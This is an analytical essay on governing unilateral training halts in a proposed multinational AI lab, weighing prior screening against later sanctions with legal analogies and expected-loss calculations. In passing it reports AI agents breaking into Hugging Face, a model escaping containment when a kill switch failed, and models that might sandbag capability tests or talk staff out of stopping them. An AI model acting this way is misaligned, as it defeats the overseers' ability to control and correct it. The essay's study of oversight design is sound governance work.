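# Should unilateral AI training halts be screened beforehand or sanctioned afterwards?

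## What is a unilateral training halt, and when can abuse of it be checked?

A unilateral training halt is a stop to the training of an AI model that one partner in a shared project can order without the others' consent. The idea comes up in proposals for a joint lab, a frontier AI project (one that works on the most capable models of its day) that several member states own and govern together. The members would pool money, chips and researchers, and each would want some assurance that the project will not build something dangerous over its objections. A right to stop training gives them that assurance, but it also lets any member stop the project for reasons unrelated to safety.

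No joint lab exists, and the published plans for one differ a good deal on who would control it. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes a board of member-state representatives and two independent expert boards, with ultimate control left to the member countries. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, takes the satellite body Intelsat as its model. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes among them. Leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, so that the US could not seize the machines once AGI existed. Forethought leaves open whether one founder could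 use a switch alone, and on what grounds.

### Stopping and restarting a run

During a training run, thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its performance. A large run can take months. Developers first pre-train the model on huge datasets, then refine it in post-training. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that scores well.

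Developers periodically save a training run in a checkpoint, which contains a copy of the parameters and the bookkeeping the algorithm needs to continue from the same place. To halt a run, operators save a final checkpoint or rely on the most recent one, then end the job and leave the chips idle. To resume, they load the checkpoint and continue, losing only the computation done since it was saved. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls the technical side "uncomplicated" and expects the delay to come from getting permission. The main loss from a halt is time, because expensive hardware sits unused while rivals keep working.

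Restarting can be much slower than stopping. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. OpenAI had also suspended many research jobs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers then reviewed those jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and some needed changes first. When OpenAI published its account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

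A stop order can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in an incident that September. OpenAI has since described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and one of them cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

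A company that halts training stops its own machines, but a joint lab's data centres would sit in several countries, and a member might want to stop chips on another member's soil. Hastings-Woodhouse wants data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote off switch. Even the US president would have to act through a designated person inside the project. Switches that leaders in nine capitals can use would need either a remote link or trusted staff at every site. Without either, a member's right to halt training would depend on the host state's willingness to comply.

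### Why one member would hold the right alone

Some proposals give the power to stop AI development to a collective body. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 treaty proposal, would give it to an international network of government AI safety institutes. The argument for giving it to each member separately starts with speed, because a committee might take too long to convene if an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse treats that possibility as speculative but not refuted.

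Committees can also outvote a member that is right. Under Forethought's scheme, most decisions need a simple majority, and pausing a run is not on the list of major decisions that need more. The US could therefore continue a run that all eight other founders thought dangerous, unless the project's safety policy, which members would adopt by supermajority, forbade it. The eight would still share the consequences of a disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse argues more generally that when people in an organisation disagree about a risk, incentives inside the project favour whoever gives the less cautious estimate. A right to halt a run without anyone else's agreement helps counter this.

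### What a member could gain from a false alarm

A genuine halt is one that a member orders because it believes the training run is dangerous, even if the run proves harmless. If the member cites safety but orders the halt for another reason, the halt is pretextual, even if the run happens to be dangerous.

The most obvious ulterior motive for a halt is to let one's own industry catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt, and they offer the figure as a reason not to pause alone. It also gives a rough idea of what a competitor could gain from a halt, since stopping the leading project's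 training for six months would erase a lead of that size.

The strength of this motive depends on what members may do outside the lab. Under Forethought's proposal, members would need the project's approval for any run above 10^27 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and would have to show that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. A state that followed these rules would gain less from halting the shared project, though it could still use the time to work on smaller models. A state that cheated could use the time to work on larger ones.

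A member of a joint lab might also halt training to preserve the balance of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries sabotage rival AI projects, or threaten to, because an advance could give one country a decisive military advantage. That scenario concerns open rivals, but a member of a joint lab may also fear that its strongest partner will profit most from the next model. A safety notice would cause the same delay as sabotage without the risks of an attack.

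A member that orders a halt could also use it as leverage, offering to lift it in return for more equity, a data centre at home or earlier access to the model. Forethought expects hard bargaining over the founding of the lab and lists threats that other countries could use to bring the US in, including withholding chip-making machines and closing their markets to American AI. Countries have no obvious reason to give up such tactics once training begins.

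A government can be both sincerely worried about a training run and glad of the delay, in which case the label for the halt depends on which motive led it to act.

### Before the halt, during it, or afterwards

Suppose a member orders a halt at noon. Under prior screening (an *ex ante* check), the chips keep running until a screener, the person or body that decides whether to allow a halt, approves the order. Under later sanction (*ex post*), the chips stop at noon, and the member faces a penalty if an inquiry later finds that it abused its right to halt. Under a provisional halt, which falls between the two, the chips stop at noon and a review held while they are off decides whether they stay off.

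Prior screening can be quick. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. But that check deals with an automated alarm inside one company, while a screener in a joint lab would be judging a government, and perhaps evidence that the government does not want to share.

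A screener can wrongly block a needed safety halt or wrongly honour a pretextual one. If halts are sanctioned only afterwards, nobody can refuse them, so the lab honours every pretextual halt for at least a while and relies on the penalty to discourage the next one. But the penalty may also deter members that sincerely fear a run from halting it, and the run then continues just as if a screener had refused. Which design is better depends largely on how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to lose some weeks of training.

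### How two AI proposals handle it

Hastings-Woodhouse addresses this choice directly, but for a different institution, a single US government project to build AGI in which employees have the right to stop a training run.

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a run immediately if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. The order would go through a single point of contact, a role that senior staff would hold in rotation. That person would stay away from the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it. The employee would then have to justify the halt. In her example, their report reaches the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour, and if the threat looks credible, the matter goes to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior sign-off. The board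 would make the final decision on resuming, possibly by supermajority. She compares the arrangement to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

In a footnote she considers the risk that someone could use a safety concern as cover for sabotage. Staff could instead submit pause *requests*, which the compliance or risk team would have to review within a short period. This would be a form of prior screening. Whether it would be fast enough depends on how quickly a loss of control could become irreversible, and she doubts that anyone can rule out the fastest scenarios in advance. So she concludes that the most risk-averse policy is to give everyone immediate authority to stop training, despite some risk of sabotage. Requiring senior approval for a stop to continue beyond the first hour should reduce that risk. Her protocol has no penalty for a stop made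 in bad faith, but it limits the abuse because a baseless stop should not last much longer than an hour.

This works because the person who stops the run is junior to the people who review the decision. A member state would not be junior to its reviewers. It would own part of the lab, probably sit on the board that hears the case, and be free to order another halt the following week. Her closest equivalent to a member state is the US president, who could also halt any run alone, and she does not require the president to justify the order.

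The supermajority for resuming would also work differently among states. Suppose Forethought's lab treated a restart as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US alone could then keep a run stopped, as could any four of the nine founders together. Even if the treaty gave every member the same right to halt, that right would be far more powerful for a member that could count on having enough votes or founders to block a restart.

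Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would instead restrict AI training worldwide, without setting up a shared lab. An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would oversee a Coalition Technical Body that runs the system day to day. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, Article IV allows the technical body to pause one run or a whole class of runs until it deems it safe to proceed. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions.

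On a plain reading, that veto covers pause orders, so either the US or China could alone cancel a safety pause, including a pause of a run on its own territory. One state could therefore insist that training continue, which is the reverse of a unilateral halt. The draft contains no exception for pause orders, and in their commentary Scher and colleagues accept that the technical body's rapid decisions are subject to a veto by any Council member. A lawyer might argue otherwise from another paragraph of Article III, which mentions a veto over the body's "recommendations", a narrower word. The draft does protect some emergency measures from an immediate veto, but pause orders are not among them. For example, the head of the technical body can tighten computing thresholds at once where waiting would pose a security risk, and the change stands for thirty days before it needs the Council's approval.

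On a literal reading, either state could also use the same veto to keep a run stopped, because the technical body's finding that a paused run may proceed is itself a decision. Either state can also prevent a run from starting. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site (larger ones are banned), and the draft does not require either side to give a reason for withholding it. A state that suspected a pretext could file a complaint under the general dispute procedure. The other side would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify its conduct, after which the Council could take up the case.

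Under these rules, neither state can order a lawful training run to stop once it is under way. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, which would let each country permanently shut off the other's chip clusters, as a possible deterrent to leaving the treaty, but they leave them out of the draft. The draft does allow a state to act alone against unlawful development, with cyberattacks or even military strikes as a last resort, and it relies on later sanctions to check abuse. The acting state publishes its reasons at the start or as soon as security permits. The Council reviews the action and can call for sanctions or require the state to give up AI hardware if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. But the Council takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. If these measures count as proactive, the state under review would have to vote for its own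 punishment, because the Council has only two members.

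## Is it worse to block a real safety stop or to honour a false one?

Courts face much the same choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that makes one party act or stop acting until a trial decides who is right. The judge has to rule early, on incomplete evidence, and can go wrong by restraining a party that did nothing unlawful or by leaving a party with a good case unprotected. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that judges estimate the probable irreparable loss from each mistake and choose the course with the smaller one. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a dispute over surgical staplers, turned the proposal into a formula. The judge should grant the injunction only if

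P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

Leubsdorf illustrated his rule with the example of a welfare claimant, which Mullenix (1987) quotes and attacks in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*. The claimant says the agency owes him another $20 a month, which would be worth $32 to him because he could buy food in bulk. The trial is five months away, neither side could recover its losses afterwards, and the judge gives the claimant a 40 per cent chance of winning. If the judge orders the payments, there is a 60 per cent chance that the agency wrongly loses $100, an expected loss of $60. If the judge refuses, there is a 40 per cent chance that the claimant wrongly loses $160, an expected loss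 of $64. Under Leubsdorf's rule, the judge should therefore order the payments even though the claimant will probably lose at trial. The case for honouring a safety halt that is probably unfounded rests on the same comparison of expected losses.

Only irreparable harm counts in this balance. A plaintiff who obtains an injunction normally has to post a bond ($5 million in the stapler case) to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, explains that whatever the defendant can recover from the bond drops out of the balance. Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz wanted courts to grant an injunction to any plaintiff who has some claim and posts a sufficient bond. Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, replied that judges should go on weighing the merits and the irreparable injury. A joint lab that followed Brooks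 and Schwartz would honour any halt if the party calling it posted a large enough bond. The bond could pay for idle chips, but it could not restore a lost lead over a rival.

### From one lawsuit to many halts

A judge estimates these quantities for a single dispute, but the founders of a joint lab would need averages, because they would be choosing a rule for every future halt before seeing any. Ignoring honest mistakes for now, suppose that a share s of all halts are needed, meaning that the run would do serious harm if it continued, and that the rest are pretextual.

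If the lab honours every halt, it loses D, the cost of one wrongly honoured halt, whenever the halt is pretextual. That comes to (1 − s)D per halt on average. Now add a screener who stops a pretextual halt with probability b and mistakenly blocks a needed one with probability a. When the screener blocks a needed halt, the lab suffers L, the net loss from continuing a dangerous run (the damage, less what the halt would have cost). Screening saves (1 − s)bD per halt and costs saL, so it beats honouring every halt when

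(1 − s)bD > saL

The two rules do equally well when L/D = (1 − s)b/(sa). If L/D is higher, meaning that a missed danger is worse relative to a false halt, the lab should honour every halt.

Suppose, for illustration, that one halt in ten is needed and the rest are pretextual, and that a screener blocks 10 per cent of needed halts and 80 per cent of pretextual ones. Out of 1,000 halts, it would block 10 needed ones and 720 pretextual ones. Screening is then worth having only if blocking a needed halt does less than 72 times the harm of honouring a pretextual one.

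If 2 per cent of real dangers strike while the screener is deciding, two of the 100 needed halts come too late. The screener blocks about ten of the other 98, and the break-even ratio falls to about 61. More abuse raises the ratio. If only one halt in 100 is needed, the screener stops 792 pretextual halts for each needed one it blocks.

Bray advises judges to use the merits mainly as a "negative filter" that turns away only plaintiffs who cannot raise a serious question. A more lenient screener could do the same. It would block very few needed halts but let more pretextual ones through.

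| Illustrative case | Share of halts needed (s) | Needed halts blocked (a) | Pretextual halts stopped (b) | Dangers striking during the check | Break-even L/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10% | 10% | 80% | none | 72 |
| Slow check | 10% | 10% | 80% | 2% | 61 |
| Heavy abuse | 1% | 10% | 80% | none | 792 |
| Lenient screener | 10% | 1% | 30% | none | 270 |
| Lenient but slow | 10% | 1% | 30% | 2% | 91 |

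Leniency makes screening much more attractive, but the delay removes most of that gain. In the last row, two-thirds of the missed dangers come from waiting and one-third from wrong refusals. A lab that wants to screen halts should therefore worry about the speed of the check at least as much as its accuracy.

Mullenix would object to the whole exercise because she thought Posner's formula gave judges a false air of precision. The early cases partly support her. In one, a federal court in Wisconsin found a "moderate" risk of harm to the plaintiffs, roughly equal harm to the defendant and a "rather low" chance of success, then decided the case on its sense of who would win. Posner had said that the formula was meant to assist analysis and was not a "quantitative straitjacket". Bray quotes a deeper criticism from the remedies scholar Douglas Laycock, who argued that such variables are ranges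 of possible developments with varying probabilities, which a single number cannot represent even in theory.

This is a fair warning about s in particular, because nobody has observed a halt of this kind. But founders choosing a rule only need to know whether L/D is well above or well below the break-even ratio, and a rough estimate of D helps them judge that.

### What a false halt costs

Idle hardware is the easiest part of D to estimate. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. If a run uses 100,000 of these chips and the lab writes them off over five years, a two-week halt wastes about $24 million of hardware, before electricity and salaries. If D included nothing else, the base case would favour honouring every halt once the expected damage from a dangerous run exceeded about $1.7 billion. With a million chips,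 the threshold would be $17 billion, which is still small for an accident with a frontier model. The lab could also use the chips for other work during the halt, such as serving customers or safety research.

Lost time matters more, and how much is lost depends on when the halt comes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a lab over an 18-month "takeoff period", which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many of the inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan warns against reading them as estimates. In the model, the lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is training anything, so a lab that stops for a month restarts with about 12 per cent more compute and can make up some of the lost time. A one-month halt at the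 start of the period delays its end by only about 11 days. At month 15, the same halt leaves more than five times as much compute unused and delays the end by about 26 days. The catch-up depends on new chips arriving on schedule during the halt, which a government trying to slow the project might be able to prevent.

Rivals gain from the delay too. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped altogether. A two-week halt would use up about 4 per cent of that year, and a three-month halt a quarter.

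These proportions assume fairly steady progress. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, says that a lab one year behind stays about one year behind when progress is steady. If progress accelerates sharply once AI systems start improving themselves, the first lab to reach that point could pull many effective years ahead. A false halt just before then could set the halted labs back by much more than the length of the halt, and a member that wanted to hurt its partners would know to order it then.

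The public may also lose by waiting. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a worldwide halt. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives this drawback much more weight. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded 97 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to about a third if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

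Bostrom favours some pauses but warns that badly implemented ones could do more harm than good. When he assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is often a few years, and for many settings he favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

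Even on Bostrom's accounting, honouring short halts can make sense. Suppose, at the extreme, that a two-week false halt delays superintelligence by two weeks and that superintelligence would have prevented every death in that time. Then D is about 2.4 million lives. With some 8 billion people alive, honouring every halt is better in the base case if continuing a dangerous run carries, on average, more than about a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. With heavy abuse, that threshold rises to about 24 per cent. If false halts last six months, it is about 28 per cent even in the base case, so the length of a false halt can matter as much as how often members abuse the right.

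Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Counting future generations too would raise L enormously, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a two-week delay would harm them very little. It would therefore justify accepting many more false halts than his numbers do.

### Honest false alarms

Some members will halt a safe run because they sincerely misjudge it, and this will happen more often as more members hold the right to halt. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose several people can each take some action alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each independently estimates the action's value, with some error. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still go ahead if just one person overestimates its value badly enough. The paper calls this the unilateralist's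 curse, and it can happen even when no one is selfish or biased.

The same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block an initiative. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example, though it accepts that national interest explains some of them. In a joint lab where any member can halt training, the most pessimistic member decides whether it continues.

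If each of N members independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a safe run dangerous, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten members and a 5 per cent error rate, it is 40 per cent. A lab whose members were all competent and honest could therefore lose time on two in five safe runs.

The extra members also catch more real dangers. If each of the ten has only a 20 per cent chance of noticing that a run is dangerous, at least one will notice 89 per cent of the time. Requiring a second member to agree before a halt would cut false alarms from 40 to 9 per cent, but it would also cut the detection rate from 89 to 62 per cent. Whether that is a good trade again depends on L/D.

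Both calculations make the strong assumption that members' judgements are independent. Members would read many of the same test results and might rely on the same experts. If all ten made the same mistakes, they would raise no more false alarms than one member would, but they would also notice no more dangers. The benefit of giving each member the right to call a halt therefore depends on members having their own evaluators and access to the raw evidence.

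Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back somewhat. A member about to halt a run should ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most worried of the ten, and go ahead only if the case still looked strong. In one worked example, an action's true value and each person's error in estimating it both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. If two people can each act alone, each should act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

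A member deciding on a halt should not copy those thresholds, because the example treats large gains and large losses as equally likely. If missing a danger is far worse than losing two weeks, the member should halt on weaker evidence. The general advice still applies to a member that sees its partners are not alarmed by the same data.

An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) includes a deliberately silly remedy in which only the tallest person may decide. This removes the group's bias, because one person's errors are equally likely to go in either direction. A joint lab could get the same effect by passing the right to halt from member to member each month. With the figures above, false alarms would drop from 40 to 5 per cent, but so would the chance of noticing a real danger, from 89 to 20 per cent, which is a poor trade-off if the danger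 is severe.

There is also some doubt about how much weight the curse deserves in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support their call for conformity. The historical record covers people who acted against the consensus in many fields, so it is weak evidence either way about halting AI training runs.

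Honest mistakes also make a screener less effective if it looks only for bad faith. If half of the unneeded halts are sincere, it will let all of those through. In the base case it then stops 360 halts instead of 720, and the break-even ratio falls from 72 to 36. A screener that judged whether the danger was real could catch both kinds of unneeded halt, but would need much more technical evidence.

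### Does the risk of catastrophe settle the matter?

If a dangerous run could end in human extinction, this arithmetic may not matter, because the lab should arguably honour every halt. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable, and point out that governments impose strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely. If L is the loss from extinction and D is some idle chips and a few weeks, L/D is in the thousands or more.

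But a false halt could make a catastrophe more likely by handing the lead to a less careful rival. The same catastrophe then appears in both L and D, and making it worse raises both in proportion, so the comparison depends on how much each decision changes its probability. If honouring a needed halt lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, then in the base case screening becomes the better rule once a false halt raises that chance by more than about 0.14 points, however bad the catastrophe.

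Even a short halt could do that. Suppose that losing the whole lead would raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 points, and that this risk builds up evenly over the year the rival needs to catch up. A false halt would then pass the 0.14-point mark after about five days. On these invented figures, the lab could honour a stop of a day or two without any check but would still have good reason to examine one that lasts a month.

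Scher and colleagues advise against a US-only pause for this reason. A joint lab that halts alone is in the same position unless its rivals are members or have agreed to similar limits.

The time may still be useful, however. In Gan's scenario, the modelled probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the lab continues at full speed. It falls to about 72 per cent if the lab stops its capability research for a month at the start, continues its safety research at the usual rate and then follows its original path a month late. That improvement does not depend on why the member ordered the halt, so a pretextual halt could make the world safer by accident if the lab used the time well and no rival took the lead.

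That is a large proviso, since Gan models the rival only as a deadline and leaves out its behaviour. The benefit of the extra month is also uncertain. Gan assumes that a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, but nobody has measured this figure. It was chosen to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The 75 per cent is also a high estimate. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the starting risk were 5 per cent, the same 8.3 per cent reduction would lower it by only about 0.4 percentage points.

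A needed halt may also achieve less than hoped. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating the current model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, and stopping a training run removes only the second. In the scenario at full speed, the two dangers are equal at every date. If the lab keeps using its newest model internally, for instance to write code, a halt to training would therefore leave half of the danger in place. L would then be smaller than the full damage the AI could do, which would weaken the case for honouring every halt.

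### Abuse that feeds on itself

The model so far holds the number of pretextual halts fixed. If halts always take effect and members face no consequences for ordering them, members may order more. The base case has nine pretextual halts for every needed one. Suppose that this is the rate with screening, and that it would triple to 27 without it. Screening would then deter or block about 25 pretextual halts for every needed one, and the break-even ratio would rise from 72 to 252.

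A member that halts the run bears some of the loss, because it owns part of the idle hardware and will wait longer for the finished model. In a lab with nine equal members, though, it bears only a ninth of that loss, and a rival industry at home could easily gain more. Its partners can also retaliate with halts of their own, which might restrain a government that cares about the project but would do little to restrain one that wants it to fail. A later sanction might deter some of the abuse that shared losses and the threat of retaliation do not.

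The damage from false halts is limited, since a member cannot stop a run that is already stopped. At worst, a member could keep the lab from training at all, and the other members would probably leave well before then. Their departure could do more harm than the halts. If each false halt adds a 1 per cent chance that the lab breaks up, and a return to competing national projects would raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, then each false halt raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That alone would not justify screening in the base case, but it would when combined with the effect of losing a few days' lead.

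Refusing halts can break up the lab as well. A government that reported a danger, was overruled and then proved right would have good reason to withdraw, and one that was sincere but wrong might also leave. Some states might never join unless they could stop the run without being overruled. The founders therefore have to consider the risk of a breakup both from refusing halts and from honouring too many, and it is far from obvious that honouring too many is the greater threat.

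That threat would grow with repetition. The partners may attribute one false alarm to caution, but after a fourth from the same member in a year, they would have good reason to revise their estimate of s for that member, and with it the break-even ratio. The rule for a member's fifth halt therefore need not be the same as the rule for its first.

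## What can a check before the halt catch, and what can it miss?

How the check works affects how many needed halts a screener blocks and how many pretextual ones it stops. A joint lab could require a second member's signature, send each request to a review team, or accept only halts that meet a condition on an agreed list. It could also hold a vote, either to approve the halt or to block it. Nobody has tried any of these checks on a government that wanted to stop a training run, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

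| Check | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second signature | One other member | What the first member shares, plus its partner's own monitoring | Minutes to hours | Training continues |
| Reviewed request | A risk team or outside panel | A written case and the lab's test results | An hour to several days | Training continues, unless the rules say otherwise |
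| Vote to approve | All members | A case put to each government | Hours to weeks | Training continues |
| Vote to block | All members | A case put to each government | Up to a fixed deadline | Training stops at the deadline |
| Fixed triggers | The founders, when they write the list | Test scores and monitoring data | Seconds, once the data exist | Training continues, unless missing data count as a trigger |

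Requiring a second signature stops a member from acting alone, but a member with a pretext needs only one willing partner. Suppose a lab has ten members, and each of the other nine has an independent 10 per cent chance of signing a pretextual halt, perhaps in return for a favour. The chance that at least one would sign is 61 per cent. If the lab named the co-signer in advance, by rotation, the chance would fall to 10 per cent, but a member with a real warning would also depend on that one person.

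The warning also has to reach the screener. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the US set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour, and the target in drills is now under ten minutes. A warning about a training run could presumably travel as fast, though judging it would take longer.

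Reviewing a halt request first lets people with technical knowledge make the decision. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law halts dangerous machines and activities, gives an example from California. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The reviewer can also be much further from the danger. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. A court could likewise decide whether to order an AI shutdown.

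Reviewers' independence matters as much as their knowledge. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where staff who disagree with a safety decision have their case heard by a panel of three, ideally from outside their chain of command. A joint lab would need reviewers whose pay and next job do not depend on the members that want to continue training.

### Voting to approve or to block

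Under the nuclear test ban treaty, a requested inspection needs members' approval, while under the chemical weapons treaty it goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. The choice between these rules would make a large difference to a training halt. Suppose a lab has nine members with equal votes, and one of them orders a needed halt. Each of the other eight independently has a 40 per cent chance of supporting it, a 40 per cent chance of opposing it and a 20 per cent chance of failing to decide in time. If the halt needs five votes, including that of the member who ordered it, it has a 41 per cent chance of going ahead. If five votes are needed to block it, that chance rises to 83 per cent.

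The vote to block also lets more pretextual halts through. Suppose each of the eight has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a pretextual halt and a 60 per cent chance of opposing it. A vote to approve would stop more than 99 per cent of such halts, and a vote to block only 59 per cent. In the base case, where one halt in ten is needed, the break-even ratio is about 15 for the vote to approve and 31 for the vote to block, so either vote is worse than no check if missing a danger is 50 times as bad as a false halt.

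Unequal votes would change the result. Forethought's plan gives the US a majority of the votes, so the US could approve all its own halts and reject everyone else's.

### Letting a list decide

Chemical plants rely heavily on fixed triggers. When a sensor reading, such as pressure, crosses a set threshold, automatic valves bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers commonly design these systems to also shut the plant down if they lose power or a signal. A joint lab could copy this by stopping a run whenever a required test result did not arrive.

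An automatic trigger avoids some human errors, such as misreading an alarm. Perez recounts that staff at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas saw several high-pressure alarms in 2014 but blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. But a trigger works only for dangers that people have listed and can measure. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that AI companies had often defined their thresholds poorly, and that many tests covered abilities far below the level that could cause a catastrophe. She wants "limit evals", harder tests that would show whether a model could, for instance, guide an amateur through making and using a bioweapon. If researchers clearly could not develop reliable tests in time, she would consider that a reason to pause.

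Members could tamper with triggers. A member that wanted a halt could rig a test so that the model failed, and one that wanted to continue could train the model to pass. Attackers have already targeted industrial safety systems. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

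### Why a screener might refuse a needed halt

Early evidence of danger is usually weak. New abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and a worrying result may have several innocent explanations. A screener who asks for proof will reject halts that the lab should accept. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a false halt, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 1 per cent. A screener who asks whether the run is more likely than not to be dangerous would refuse every halt where that chance is between 1 and 50 per cent.

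Whistleblower law has a similar problem. US law protects federal contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such a danger may be hard to prove for AI. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. A screener could apply the proposal's standard to halts, but a member using a safety concern as a pretext could probably meet it too, since most frontier runs give some grounds for worry.

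The other members also gain from continuing. They have paid for the chips and may fear a rival outside the lab, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects that fear to tempt a project into accepting some risk of catastrophe when its tests are inconclusive. A refusal can therefore be a pretext, just as a halt can. A government that wants the model on time can call the evidence weak, and this is hard to disprove when early evidence is vague. Outside reviewers would help, but they would still rely on test results from staff who have spent months on the training run.

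A capable model may also distort the evidence about itself, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

Screeners who are unsure will ask for more tests, and the run will continue while they wait. Suppose a dangerous run has 100 days left, and the harm is equally likely to begin on any of them. A two-day check would finish too late in 2 per cent of cases, and a two-week check in 14 per cent. The true shares are probably higher, because members are more likely to order a halt when they think the danger is close.

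### Which claims are worth checking?

*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) studies a more general version of the screener's problem. A decision-maker must choose between a new policy and the status quo. Several people, called agents, hold relevant information, but each also wants a particular outcome. The decision-maker cannot pay or fine them, but can check what any of them says, at a cost. Each agent's information is a number, *t*, which measures how much it adds to the policy's value for the decision-maker and is negative if the information counts against the policy. A decision-maker who knew all these numbers would do best to adopt the policy whenever their sum was positive.

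Erlanson and Kleiner proved that the best scheme is a kind of weighted vote. Each agent can cast a plain vote, which carries a fixed baseline weight, or make a specific claim about *t*. If checking the claim costs *c*, a claim in favour counts for *t* − *c* and a claim against counts for *t* + *c*, so claims that cost more to check move the total less. The decision-maker adopts the policy if the total is above zero. A claim needs checking only if it is decisive, meaning that the agent would have lost with a plain vote. If the check shows that the claim is false, the agent loses. Agents therefore have no reason to lie, because an exaggerated claim either makes no difference or gets caught.

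Suppose members A, B and C are voting on whether to halt training. A claims to have evidence for a halt worth 10 units, which would cost 2 units to check, so the claim counts for 8. B and C cast plain votes against the halt, each worth −3. The total is +2, which favours halting. If A had cast a plain vote worth only 1, the total would have been −5, so A's claim is decisive and the lab should check it. If A had claimed only 7 units, the total would have been −1, so training would have continued and the lab would not have needed to check anything.

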